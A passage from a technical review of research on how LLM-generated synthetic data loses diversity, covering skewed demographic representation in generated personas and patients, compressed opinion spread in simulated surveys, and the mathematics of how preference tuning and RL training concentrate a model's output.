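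Counting every mention of a disease, instead of each disease once, raises the figures to 62% and 54%. The missing diseases are therefore mostly ones the test sets mention less often, as one would expect if the losses were in the long tail. But the comparison matched names almost exactly, so a disease counted as missing if the generated text used a synonym. The test sets are also not a sample of the patients the generated text was meant to represent, so a real collection of clinical notes might lack many of the same diseases.

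*Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) describes GPTKB 2.0, a database of about 1.6 million entities drawn from a language model. Of these, 83.6% occur fewer than five times and 55.6% only once. In a random sample of 1,000 entities, 36.8% were not in Wikidata, the large public database linked to Wikipedia. Some of those may be invented rather than obscure, but the result suggests that language models can produce at least some rare entities. A model that can name thousands of obscure people and places may still call the hero Elias when a prompt leaves the choice open.

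Naming a rare entity in the prompt solves only part of the problem. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) covers 3,000 entities of varying popularity and measures how quickly the vocabulary grows as models write more about each group. Texts about little-known natural disasters and rivers used a narrower vocabulary than texts about famous ones, but the difference almost vanished for cars. Where this happens, a dataset could include every river on a list and still describe the obscure ones in much the same words.

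### Facts and ideas

Generated texts about one subject can also repeat the same facts. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, prompted 27 systems about 155 topics, with 200 differently worded requests for each. They split the answers into individual claims, grouped claims with the same meaning, and calculated the effective number of different claims from the entropy (the Hill number of order 1). For a fair comparison, they cut the samples to the same estimated completeness.

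Every system's claims were less varied than those in the top 40 Google results for the topic. GPT-5 came closest, averaging 2,621 effective claims compared with at least 3,110 for the web pages. Smaller models made more varied claims than larger ones, which Wright and colleagues tentatively attribute to large models memorizing more. For topics tied to a particular country, the claims reflected the English Wikipedia more than the local-language one in five of eight countries, and in none did they reflect the local-language one more.

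Diversity rose over successive releases in three of the four model families, but not in Qwen. GPT-5 showed one of the largest gains, and its successors may have narrowed the gap further. However, the 155 topics are an easy test because they all have reasonably good Wikipedia articles. A model might do worse on a subject that few people have written about.

Language models' metaphors for time are repetitive, but less so than one well-known study claimed. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for metaphors about time and reported that the answers formed two main groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models and used another model to label what each answer compared time to. The 750 answers contained 37 different comparisons.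 Rivers appeared in 80.5% of answers and weavers in 13.6%, while sculptors and pickpockets were both more common than weavers.

So the rare metaphors survived, but mostly in answers that listed several. Of the 617 answers that gave only one, 85.1% used a river, and the effective number of comparisons fell from 6.2 to 1.9. A developer who wants one metaphor per example would get results close to these. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so it overstates the problem for metaphors in general. Neither study collected metaphors from people, who may well compare time to a river very often too, so a collision ratio can't be calculated.

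### Sentence structure

The best way to compare style is to have a model rewrite the target text. In *Domain Regeneration*, Ju, Blix and Williams (2025) gave Llama and Mistral models the first 256 words of Wikipedia articles or the first 180 words of news articles and asked for the rest. For a third set, they gave only the titles of questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a forum where people answer questions in simple language. The generated texts therefore had roughly the same subjects as the originals, which makes differences in style easier to see.

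They then compared the two sets on sentence length, readability and several measures of grammar. The readability measure, the Flesch-Kincaid score, estimates the US school grade needed to understand a text from the length of its words and sentences:

| | Mean grade | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| News, human | 12.6 | 8.2 |
| News, Llama 2 70B | 12.7 | 2.1 |
| News, Llama 3.3 70B | 13.8 | 3.2 |
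| Wikipedia, human | 10.8 | 2.7 |
| Wikipedia, Llama 2 70B | 12.4 | 2.1 |

Llama 2's news articles had almost the same average readability score as human-written ones, but only about a quarter of the spread. Very easy and very difficult articles had mostly disappeared, which comparing averages would not have revealed. Some of the human spread may come from badly formatted web pages, because the scores were calculated on uncleaned text. But Llama 2's spread was also narrower on Wikipedia, where human scores vary much less than on news, which suggests that formatting is not the whole explanation.

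The grammar measures rely on a parser, a program that turns a sentence into a tree of nested phrases. One measure, the Yngve score, is high for sentences that put a lot of structure before the main verb, such as "That the bank had blocked my card without telling me was a surprise." These sentences, which English speakers use occasionally, form a long tail in the human text. The generated text had a shorter but still visible tail, and the number of different phrase types per sentence also varied less than in the human text.

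Parse depth, the number of levels in the tree, was the exception. In most cases the tail of its distribution stayed similar to the human one, so the models could still nest phrases as deeply as people do, even though they used fewer of the rarer structures. In the simple explanations, the overall spread of parse depth also stayed close to the human one.

The narrowing was consistent across the models, but the changes in the average varied. Llama's news and Wikipedia articles were generally more complex than the originals, and its simple explanations were often simpler. Ju and colleagues conclude that the models exaggerate the features of a genre instead of drifting toward one neutral style. Mistral's smaller models sometimes moved in the opposite direction. Ju and colleagues also noticed when reading the texts that Llama 2 replaced British spellings with American ones, ended encyclopedia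 articles with "In conclusion", and added quotations from famous people to news stories.

The prompts may have caused part of the narrowing, since they used the same request for "well-structured and informative" writing for every article of a given type. The models are also old by current standards. The direction of the result is probably more reliable than the exact figures.

### Vocabulary within and between texts

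A generated text can have a rich vocabulary even when the dataset does not, because many of the same words recur from one text to the next. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) compares 120 model-written texts with 240 by people. The model's texts scored 43.0 on a measure of variety within passages of fixed length, and the human texts scored 38.5. Across whole collections, however, *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) reports that vocabulary grows much faster in human data than in synthetic data, whichever model wrote it.

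Using several generators restores some of the missing vocabulary but does less for grammar. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) compares *New York Times* articles with versions by six models from 2023. The grammar used in the analysis has a separate entry for each use of a word, so "law" in "there is a law that..." counts apart from the ordinary noun. The journalists used roughly twice as many of these entries as any one model, but a sample of the same size drawn from all six models had more entries than the journalists' text.

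The same mixture did not restore the variety of sentence constructions. Their entropy was 3.34 in the human articles, 3.22 to 3.28 in the models' articles, and 3.27 in the mixture. Each model added a few rare constructions of its own, but all six overused the same common ones.

Missing grammatical categories are weaker evidence of loss. The mixture lacked 66 of the word categories that the journalists used, and 43 of those were among the rarest tenth. But the journalists' text lacked 70 categories that the models used, and five of the six models spread their words over the categories more evenly than the journalists did. In samples of 25,000 sentences, some rare categories will be absent by chance, whether journalists or models wrote the text.

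## Missing groups, dialects and opinions

A group of people can be missing from generated data in three ways. Its members may appear too rarely, they may all be alike, or they may be portrayed as outsiders imagine them.

Clinical cases generated by LLMs can include too few women. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* compares cases from three Chinese models with national figures. Women made up only 20.8% of one model's hypertension cases, compared with 57.6% of real ones.

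Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) give examples of the other two in *Large language models that replace human participants*. They asked language models what it is like to be a non-binary person in the United States, and the models often wrote about the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored. Non-binary people's own answers to the same question varied more. One used both "he" and "they", and another wrote about misconceptions over who counts as non-binary. When the prompt asked for the views of a person with impaired vision on immigration, GPT-4 mentioned not being able to fully see pictures of crowds at the border, which is how a sighted person might expect a blind person to talk.

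Generating more examples of a group helps only with the first problem. A bank that generates twice as many synthetic complaints from disabled customers may get twice as many copies of one stereotype.

### Gender, age and ethnicity in generated datasets

Medicine is a good field for measuring representation because statistics on who has each disease provide a target. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* covers 36,000 short patient descriptions generated by two models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, for 18 medical conditions. The table shows the gap between each group's share of the generated descriptions and its share in US disease statistics, apparently in percentage points. Each entry gives the median over the 18 conditions, with the range in brackets.

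| | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +44 (−12 to +75) | +31 (−21 to +81) |
| Asian | −4.6 (−37 to 0) | −4.4 (−35 to +47) |
| Hispanic | −14 (−27 to +0.7) | −8.8 (−26 to +53) |
| White | −8.2 (−56 to +33) | −21 (−63 to +41) |

Black patients were mostly over-represented, which left a smaller share for everyone else. This doesn't help Black patients if a student model trained on these descriptions learns to treat being Black as a sign of disease. A check for repetition would have missed the problem, since fewer than 0.1% of the pairs compared were near-duplicates.

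Age can be skewed as well. Veenhuizen and O'Malley (2025), in *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, asked two older GPT models for 250 UK patients each without specifying their demographics. Both sets lacked very young and older patients. They also differed from the 2021 census in sex and ethnicity, though this is less certain because a classifier inferred both from the patients' names. If the models reused a few names, as they do in fiction, any mistakes the classifier made on those names would have been repeated.

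In *Synthetic Patient–Physician Conversations Simulated by Large Language Models*, all 40 generated plastic surgery patients were women between 25 and 65, although the prompts didn't mention gender. How surprising this is depends on the share of men among real patients. If 10% were men, 40 independent draws would all be women about 1.5% of the time, but if 5% were, about 13% of the time.

Models can also over-represent a minority. *The Personality Trap* (2026) describes personas that older models generated from answers to personality tests. GPT-4o made 29% of its personas non-binary, far more than in any national population, yet Latin people were almost absent from the models' personas. The personas' average age was between 28 and 32.

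The way a dataset categorizes people can leave some of them out. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) compares personas for 41 occupations with US labor statistics. The prompts allowed more than one race per person, but the four models assigned multiple races much less often than they would need to in order to match the statistics. *Synthetic CVs To Build and Test Fairness-Aware Hiring Tools* (2025) presents a dataset in which each CV highlights only one demographic trait. The 270 CVs that vary by gender are evenly split between men and women, and most of the 180 that vary by age belong to people of 40 or younger. No CV presents someone as both a woman and in her forties, and an audit that counted gender and age separately would not detect this gap.

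Other generated datasets have realistic shares of demographic groups. *PopResume* (2026) contains 60,884 applicant profiles based on US census records, and its mix of gender and race in each of five occupations follows the labor market. In *Synthetic patient and interview transcript creator*, the ethnicity and age of 1,000 synthetic patients did not differ significantly from regional statistics. Neither did disability, but the program had assigned it using published rates. These results show that a dataset can have realistic shares when real statistics determine who is in it, but not that a language model would produce those shares by itself.

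Synthetic data can also have correct totals but the wrong correlations between traits. *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity* gave three current models summary statistics for hip fracture patients and asked for individual records. All three closely matched the average age of about 86, but the correlations between variables, which the prompt did not supply, differed substantially from the real ones. GPT-5.6 Sol also failed to match a supplied average. Its patients averaged 4.9 on a score of independence at admission, compared with 15.9 for the real patients.

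### Groups as outsiders describe them

Wang and colleagues tested whether a model asked to answer as a member of a group gives answers closer to those of actual members or to those of outsiders imitating a member. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States and collected both kinds of answers. They then asked four models from 2023 to answer as members of 16 groups, collecting 100 answers per group and model for each question, and compared these with the human answers using six measures of similarity.

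With four models and six measures, each question gives 24 comparisons. The table shows how many found the model significantly closer to the outsiders:

| | What life is like as a member (of 24) | Two political questions (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |

On the political questions, the answers generated for Generation Z (27 of 48) and women (26 of 48) were also closer to outsiders' imitations more often than not. The six measures overlap, so 23 of 24 is weaker evidence than 23 separate experiments would be. The effect did not appear when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive, perhaps because identity made little difference to those answers.

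The result for White people is useful because they are not rare. Wang and colleagues suggest that it matters who mentions a group by name. People seldom state their own identity when they write online, so a phrase such as "a White person" or "a blind person" may come mostly from people outside the group. They did not check this in the training data, but a further test supports it. When they replaced the label "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre, the generated answers usually moved closer to those that Black men gave. Names helped less for White men and women.

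The answers were also too similar within each group, for nearly every combination of model, group and measure. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five possible ratings across 100 answers. Part of this gap in ratings could come from the scoring, since people rated their own answers while GPT-3.5 rated the models' answers. But the models' free text also varied less than people's.

Specifying one trait can introduce assumptions about others. Rios-Sialer had Claude 3.5 Haiku write love stories about a nurse. By default, the nurse was a woman in a relationship with a man. When the opening made the nurse male, same-sex relationships became more common, though in some stories that began with a nurse and "his partner", the model still made the nurse a woman. A developer who asks for male nurses to balance a dataset could therefore introduce an association between male nurses and being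 gay.

Dialect seems to be stereotyped in the same way, although far fewer counts have been published than for gender or ethnicity. Wang and colleagues asked models to comment on a friend's social media post. Writing as a Black woman, Llama 2 started most of its replies with "Oh, girl", and GPT-4's replies included "Hey sis". Writing as a White man, GPT-4 used "Hey buddy". Counting dialect words would miss this problem, because a caricature contains plenty of them. A better test would compare how often each feature occurs in the generated text and in recordings or writing by people who use the dialect. A variety of English can also disappear, as when Llama 2 replaced British spellings with American ones in the regenerated articles described earlier.

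### Opinions in simulated surveys

Surveys provide the best evidence on missing opinions, because each real respondent's answer is known. In a method called silicon sampling, a researcher describes a respondent to a language model and asks how that person would answer. Chuyao Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, traces the method to Argyle and colleagues (2023), who found that GPT-3 reproduced patterns of correlation in an American election survey. But Bisbee and colleagues (2024) found that synthetic answers varied too little, changed with the prompt and produced regression coefficients that differed from those in human data.

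Synthetic answers that vary too little are a problem even when their average is right. The sample size needed to detect a given difference is proportional to the variance, so a researcher who planned a survey using synthetic answers with half the real standard deviation would recruit only a quarter of the people needed.

Later studies tested more models and more kinds of data. *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models against seven datasets. Four of the datasets follow the same people over time (two American studies, one British and one Chinese), and three are snapshots of the US population, including the census. The paper checked five kinds of pattern: the distribution of single variables, associations between pairs, predictions from several variables, the order of life events such as marriage, and how that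 order depends on a person's background.

The models compressed real variety into simplified types of people. Individual variables varied too little, and the links between them were often too strong. This result applies when the prompt gives only a few facts about each person. Preliminary results suggest that training on social science data makes the output more realistic.

Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, found the same with newer models and much fuller profiles. The study gave six models the characteristics of 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories and asked them to predict each person's satisfaction with life. The table shows the average standard deviation among people at the same income level:

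| | Standard deviation | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | 2.17 | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.64 | 24% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.02 | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.98 | 55% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.95 | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.90 | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.86 | 60% |

Some of this shortfall may come from asking the models for predictions. Even the best possible predictions vary less than real outcomes, because a profile never explains everything about a person. If the profiles explained 16% of the variance within an income group, the best predictions would have a standard deviation √0.16 = 40% as large as the real one, which is about what GPT-5.6 Luna produced. So the table does not prove that the models misjudged anyone, but a developer who used the predictions as simulated people would still get a population with too little variety.

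Life satisfaction varies more among poor people than among richer ones, and all six models still reproduced this pattern after an adjustment for the smaller overall spread of their answers. Claude Sonnet 5 did so almost as well when the profiles left out income, so it must have relied on other details associated with poverty.

The same data shows how reduced variation makes groups look like stereotypes. Among real respondents, average satisfaction rises by 0.217 with each step up a ten-step income scale, or a tenth of the standard deviation within a group. GPT-5.6 Luna's average rose by 0.256 per step, which is 0.3 of its much smaller standard deviation. A student model trained on its answers would therefore learn from data in which income groups overlap far less than they do in reality.

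In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) compared personas from 28 models with respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, on 52 questions about attitudes. The personas' attitudes were more tightly correlated than the respondents'. This suggests that synthetic personas also leave out people with unusual combinations of views, such as religious conservatives who support legal abortion.

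Chuyao Wang's own experiments show that simulated survey answers may reflect little about individual people. The experiments used 42 questions from the European Social Survey in 30 countries, with 685 respondents per country. When the prompt to a Qwen model gave only gender, age and birth year, the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, but adding education, income, politics and other details brought no consistent improvement. Within countries, the simulated answers had almost no relation to individual respondents' real answers. Averaging neighboring countries' real answers gave a more accurate estimate of a country's average than the model did with any version of the prompt.

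Both models in those experiments were small and old (Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B), and newer ones may use personal details better. But simple statistical methods are still competitive. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) scores synthetic respondents on how well they preserve the relationships in human survey data. The best language model scored 0.81, and a standard statistical model fitted to other respondents scored 0.82. A simple classifier could tell every model's answers from people's almost perfectly.

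The problem extends beyond Western surveys and questions about oneself. *AI as Respondent* compares models' ratings of family descriptions with those of people in experiments in China and the United States. The variance of the models' ratings was between 1.1 and 2.1, compared with 2.4 to 2.6 for people, and the models' ratings differed less between subgroups.

Models do not always compress the range of opinions. Qwen3.5-2B's answers to Skobelev and colleagues' surveys had a realistic spread but were often wrong, so a developer who corrects only the spread may not fix the opinions.

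### Are low-resource languages hit first?

Most of these studies use English and large national surveys. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, argue that communities with less data have more to lose. Their position paper is about model collapse, the loss of diversity over successive models, and it uses "low-resource" for communities that lack money and computing power as well as text. The argument has several steps, with different kinds of support:

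| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Low-resource languages already lie in the tail | Measured on one old model |
| Training on generated text erodes the tail first | Theory and experiments, mostly in well-resourced or artificial settings |
| These languages therefore deteriorate first | Inferred, with one preliminary test |
| Their text will become synthetic faster | Inferred from costs |
| Their speakers cannot afford the real data that would help | Inferred from cost estimates and a theoretical model |

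For the first step, Jarvis and colleagues measured the perplexity of sentences in several languages under GPT-2, a 2019 model. Perplexity is high when a model gives a text low probability. Indonesian and Albanian had higher perplexity than English and French, as the argument requires. But GPT-2 was trained mainly on English, so the result is weak evidence of where these languages lie in a modern multilingual model's distribution.

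Jarvis and colleagues then added generated sentences to each language's collection. Perplexity fell in every language, and the languages began to overlap. They take this as a sign of homogenization but call it preliminary. The result is weak support for the third step. Models tend to give their own output high probability, so adding such text should lower perplexity whether or not anything has been lost. The largest shifts were in Swedish and Polish, not in Indonesian or Albanian, the paper's examples of languages in the tail. The paper also gives two figures for the number of added sentences, 2,000 and 5,000.

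The fourth step depends on how people use the technology. Suppose a language has 1 million human-written pages and its speakers generate another million with LLMs, so half of its text is synthetic. If English has 1 billion human-written pages and gains 100 million generated ones, only 9% of its text is synthetic. Jarvis and colleagues think something like this is plausible because text is cheap to generate and expensive to collect. They also consider the case where every language has the same synthetic share, and note that well-resourced languages might then suffer more at first.

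The last step combines two estimates. The first is that paying the writers of the training text would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the language model. The second, from a theoretical model, is that reducing error tenfold takes 10 times as much data if all of it is real, but 100 times as much if a tenth of it is synthetic. Both estimates are uncertain, but it seems reasonable that a remedy requiring more real text is harder to apply where such text is scarce.

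Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge a further reason for doubt, which is that developers normally tell a multilingual model which language to write in. A language cannot vanish from a dataset if a tenth of the prompts specify it, although its dialects, rare words and local subjects still can. The paper's concern about filters is better established. The makers of one widely used web corpus discarded any page that contained one of about 400 "bad words", which also removed text by people who had reclaimed a slur as a name for themselves.

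Low-resource communities are probably more exposed, but nobody has yet shown how much faster they lose representation. A direct test would be to train successive multilingual models with the same share of synthetic data in every language and compare their losses on real text from each language.

### The corpus or the population?

One objection to all these comparisons is that real text is skewed too. The researchers who found only women among the plastic surgery patients attributed this to medical literature and media coverage, which mostly feature women. If so, the model may have reproduced its training text faithfully. But they did not examine that text, so the model could also have exaggerated a smaller imbalance.

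Separating the two takes three numbers: a group's share of the population (p), of the training corpus (c) and of the generated data (g). The total loss is the product of the loss in the corpus and the loss in the generator:

g/p = (c/p) × (g/c)

Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population, 4% of the corpus and 1% of the generated data. Its share of the corpus is 40% of its share of the population, and its share of the generated data is 25% of its share of the corpus. Overall, the generated data represents the group at 10% of its true share. Better sampling might fix the drop from 4% to 1%, but not the drop from 10% to 4%.

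Few audits of people report all three numbers, partly because developers rarely publish their training data. OLMo 3's public data would make such an audit possible, just as it let Hamilton and Mimno check for lighthouses.

The right comparison depends on what the dataset is for. A developer who replaces web text with synthetic text for pre-training needs to know whether the change worsens representation, so the right comparison is with the web text being replaced. A simulated survey has to match the population, even if the training corpus is skewed. For a tool that has to work equally well for everyone, both comparisons may be wrong. Most construction laborers in *PopResume* are men because the dataset reflects the labor market, but testing whether a hiring tool is fair to women in construction requires more women than that. The evenly split CVs are better suited to that test.

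The population used for comparison needs to be defined carefully. Real hip fracture patients in the rehabilitation data averaged 85.6 years old, so a generated set that matched the census would be badly wrong. Veenhuizen and O'Malley compared patients with the general public, but older people see doctors more often, so the absence of older patients is probably worse than the comparison suggests. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) examines a million Korean persona records from NVIDIA that cover ages 19 to 99. That range leaves out every child if the comparison is with all Koreans, but only people aged 100 or more, about 0.02% of the total, if it is with adults.

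## How training and sampling settings concentrate a model's output

Training and sampling settings can each give a group a smaller share of the generated text than it has in the training corpus.

### What next-token training aims at

Pre-training minimizes cross-entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ, where pᵢ is the true probability of a token and qᵢ is the probability the model assigns to it. This loss is lowest when qᵢ equals pᵢ for every token, including rare ones. The objective therefore pushes a base model to match the full distribution without over-representing common text.

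But rare items have little effect on the penalty. If a word has a true probability of 1 in 10,000 and the model gives it a tenth of that, the penalty rises by only about 0.00014. Giving a word 29% when its true probability is 30% raises the penalty more, by about 0.00024. So training does more to correct a slight error on a common word than a tenfold error on a rare one, and the model also has fewer examples of the rare word to learn from.

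These errors can make a model too repetitive or too varied. Skobelev and colleagues derived the collision ratio to expect from a model trained on a limited sample:

E[R] = 1 + (variance + squared bias + alignment) / C(target)

Variance measures how much the learned probabilities change from one training run to another, and bias is their average error. Both terms raise R. The alignment term is 2Σ pᵢbᵢ, where bᵢ is the average error on item i. It is negative when the errors take probability away from common items, and it can outweigh the other two terms. When Skobelev and colleagues trained thousands of small models on artificial languages with known probabilities, they got errors in both directions. Imperfect learning alone therefore doesn't explain why assistants repeat themselves so much.

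### How preference tuning sharpens the distribution

The usual objective in preference tuning is to maximize

E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

where r(y) is the reward for answer y (a score based on raters' comparisons), π is the model being tuned, and π_ref is the reference, a copy of the model from before this stage. The KL divergence penalizes moving away from the reference, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, needs no separate reward model but has an optimum of the same form.

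To find that optimum, set the derivative with respect to each probability π(y) to zero, with a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to 1:

r(y) − β[ln π(y) − ln π_ref(y) + 1] − λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

So the tuned model keeps the reference's probabilities but multiplies each one by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

Now suppose that raters have a typicality bias, meaning that they prefer familiar text apart from its quality. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, represent this by splitting the reward into true usefulness and a bonus for text that the reference model makes likely:

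r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

Substituting this into the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

If several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, so their relative probabilities depend only on the power term. Any positive α makes the exponent greater than 1, which widens the gap between likely and unlikely answers.

When α equals β, the exponent is 2. If three equally good answers have reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing each square by their sum, 0.46, gives new probabilities of about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The first answer was 6 times as likely as the last and is now 36 times as likely. The collision ratio relative to the reference is 1.42.

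The power applies to the probability of each complete text, so a subject that people write about in many different ways loses share to one with a standard wording. Suppose a base model writes complaints, and a single stock letter about a blocked card has a probability of 0.5, while ten different letters about access to branches have a probability of 0.05 each. After squaring, the stock letter has 91% of the total and the access letters together have 9%, even though familiarity was the only reason raters preferred some letters to others.

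### Evidence that raters prefer typical text

Psychologists have long found that people tend to like things they have seen before and to judge text that is easy to process as more truthful. Zhang, Yu and colleagues looked for these tendencies in preference data using HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness separately. They collected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and checked whether the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability also had the higher helpfulness rating.

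The more typical response won more often than chance would predict. Estimates of α were 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. A difference of one standard deviation in typicality multiplied the odds of winning by 1.42 to 1.47, which would raise an even chance to about 59%. Adjusting for correctness across all 28,283 pairs gave somewhat lower estimates, 0.46 and 0.49.

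A second test in *Verbalized Sampling* covers four preference datasets and five smaller base models. The models gave the preferred answer the higher probability 51.6% to 61.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is weaker evidence of bias because the test did not match the answers on quality, and a better answer may also be more probable. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one dataset, so some of the agreement is with GPT-4 rather than with people.

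Even in the matched pairs, two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness. If the clearer answers are also more typical, part of α reflects real quality.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the average multiplied by the length. For a 200-token answer, an α of 0.57 on the average corresponds to 0.57/200, or about 0.003, on the total. With β at 0.1, the exponent is then 1.03, compared with 6.7 if 0.57 is used directly. With β at 0.001, it would be about 3.9. The bias could have almost no effect on a model's variety or a very large one, depending on the strength of the penalty (β) and the length of the text.

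### Why a KL penalty does not preserve variety

Even with a KL penalty keeping the tuned model near the reference, rare answers can have far too little probability to matter in a dataset of any practical size. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that the penalty prevents mode collapse, but the proof shows only that the optimum gives some probability to every answer the reference can produce.

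GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, calculated how small. For any two answers, the optimum gives

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] · exp([r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β)

Suppose the reference model makes two answers equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1. With β at 0.001, a common setting, the higher-reward answer becomes e¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴³) times as likely as the other. A reward model that scored letters from one group slightly lower than the rest would in effect remove them from the output.

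When two answers get equal rewards, the exponential factor is 1, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. This is common in reinforcement learning on math, where every correct answer gets a reward of 1 and every wrong one gets 0. A correct solution that was a hundred times rarer than the standard one therefore remains a hundred times rarer.

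In practice, a rare answer can become even rarer. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random number that was either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across a range of KL penalty strengths, all but one run ended with the model producing only one of the numbers, usually the 1 that the base model already favored. The optimum would have kept both. But the expected reward is the same however the model divides its probability between two equally good answers, so only the penalty counters a drift toward one of them. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure toward collapse to the reward objective itself, and says the KL penalty counteracts it but has to be tuned carefully.

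Researchers disagree about whether a different penalty would solve the problem. Reversing the usual penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), to KL(π_ref‖π) would penalize the model more heavily for losing outputs that the reference model produces, which seems better for variety. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that developers have neglected such alternatives. GX-Chen and colleagues found that either order can produce varied or concentrated output, depending mostly on the rewards, the reference probabilities and β. Neither order raises the probability of a rare answer relative to that of an equally rewarded common one.

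Their own remedy changes the rewards. For every answer above a quality threshold, it replaces the reward with

r(z) + β[ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)]

where z is a good answer that the reference makes likely. The rarer an answer was, the larger its bonus, and at the optimum all good answers are equally likely. In the test with 1 and 2, many runs then produced both numbers about equally often. On open-ended chat prompts the gain was smaller. Qwen3-1.7B gave an average of 4.1 or 4.6 distinct kinds of answer, depending on the penalty, compared with 3.9 or 4.0 after standard training, but a measure based on embeddings did not improve. Equal probability is also the wrong aim for a dataset that should match a population.

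### Where OLMo 3 loses its variety

The formulas describe the end point of one kind of training, but a real assistant goes through several stages. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 versions of OLMo 3 7B saved at different stages. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured variety by the average distance between the answers' embeddings.

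OLMo 3's post-training splits into separate lines. Think models write out their reasoning before answering, and Instruct models answer directly. Both go through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. RL-Zero models skip the first two stages. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety:

| | Fine-tuning on examples | Preference tuning (DPO) | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
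|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | | | −7 | 93% |

Think lost almost all its variety during fine-tuning, before any preference data was used. Its 2.3 million fine-tuning examples came from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and Karouzos and colleagues suspect that this narrow sourcing caused the drop. Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources, and it had more variety left after fine-tuning for DPO to remove.

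The comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the data from the effect of training order. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model, so the −38 in the table is a partial recovery from −62. Broader data may have caused the recovery, but further training of a collapsed model on almost any new data might have had some of the same effect.

Reinforcement learning restored a little variety in Think, mainly in code and summaries, but reduced it in Instruct. On a set of school math problems, Instruct lost variety equal to 37% of the base model's during this stage, as the reward concentrated probability on the main correct method. OLMo's developers used no KL penalty at this stage, and Karouzos and colleagues suggest that this allowed Think to recover answers that earlier training had suppressed. However, *SAGE*, a paper on training reasoning models, points out that without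 the penalty a model may learn to exploit flaws in the reward.

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement using only correct answers on six tasks with checkable answers. In one set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all of it came from removing wrong answers. In math, 57% to 64% of the loss remained, and in a test of following precise instructions, 83% remained.

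Stories and opinions have no wrong answers to remove in this sense. On PRISM, a collection of prompts about contested values, Think lost 78% of the base model's variety. For stories, the Vendi Score fell from 6.9 effective stories out of 16 in the base model to about 2.6 in both Think and Instruct. A model judge still chose their stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the variety but won only about half of its comparisons. Developers who choose a generator by the quality of individual answers will therefore tend to choose a repetitive one.

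The stories became more alike between the base model and Think, even though their wording became more varied. The distance between embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure of distinct n-grams rose from 0.23 to 0.80. A check for repeated phrases would therefore have missed the change.

Preventing the Think models from writing out their reasoning did not restore the variety, which suggests that the loss is in the trained model rather than in the format of its answers. Karouzos and colleagues did not compare any of the models with human writing, so their percentages measure each model's distance from the base model rather than from a real population.

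### Temperature, nucleus and min-p sampling

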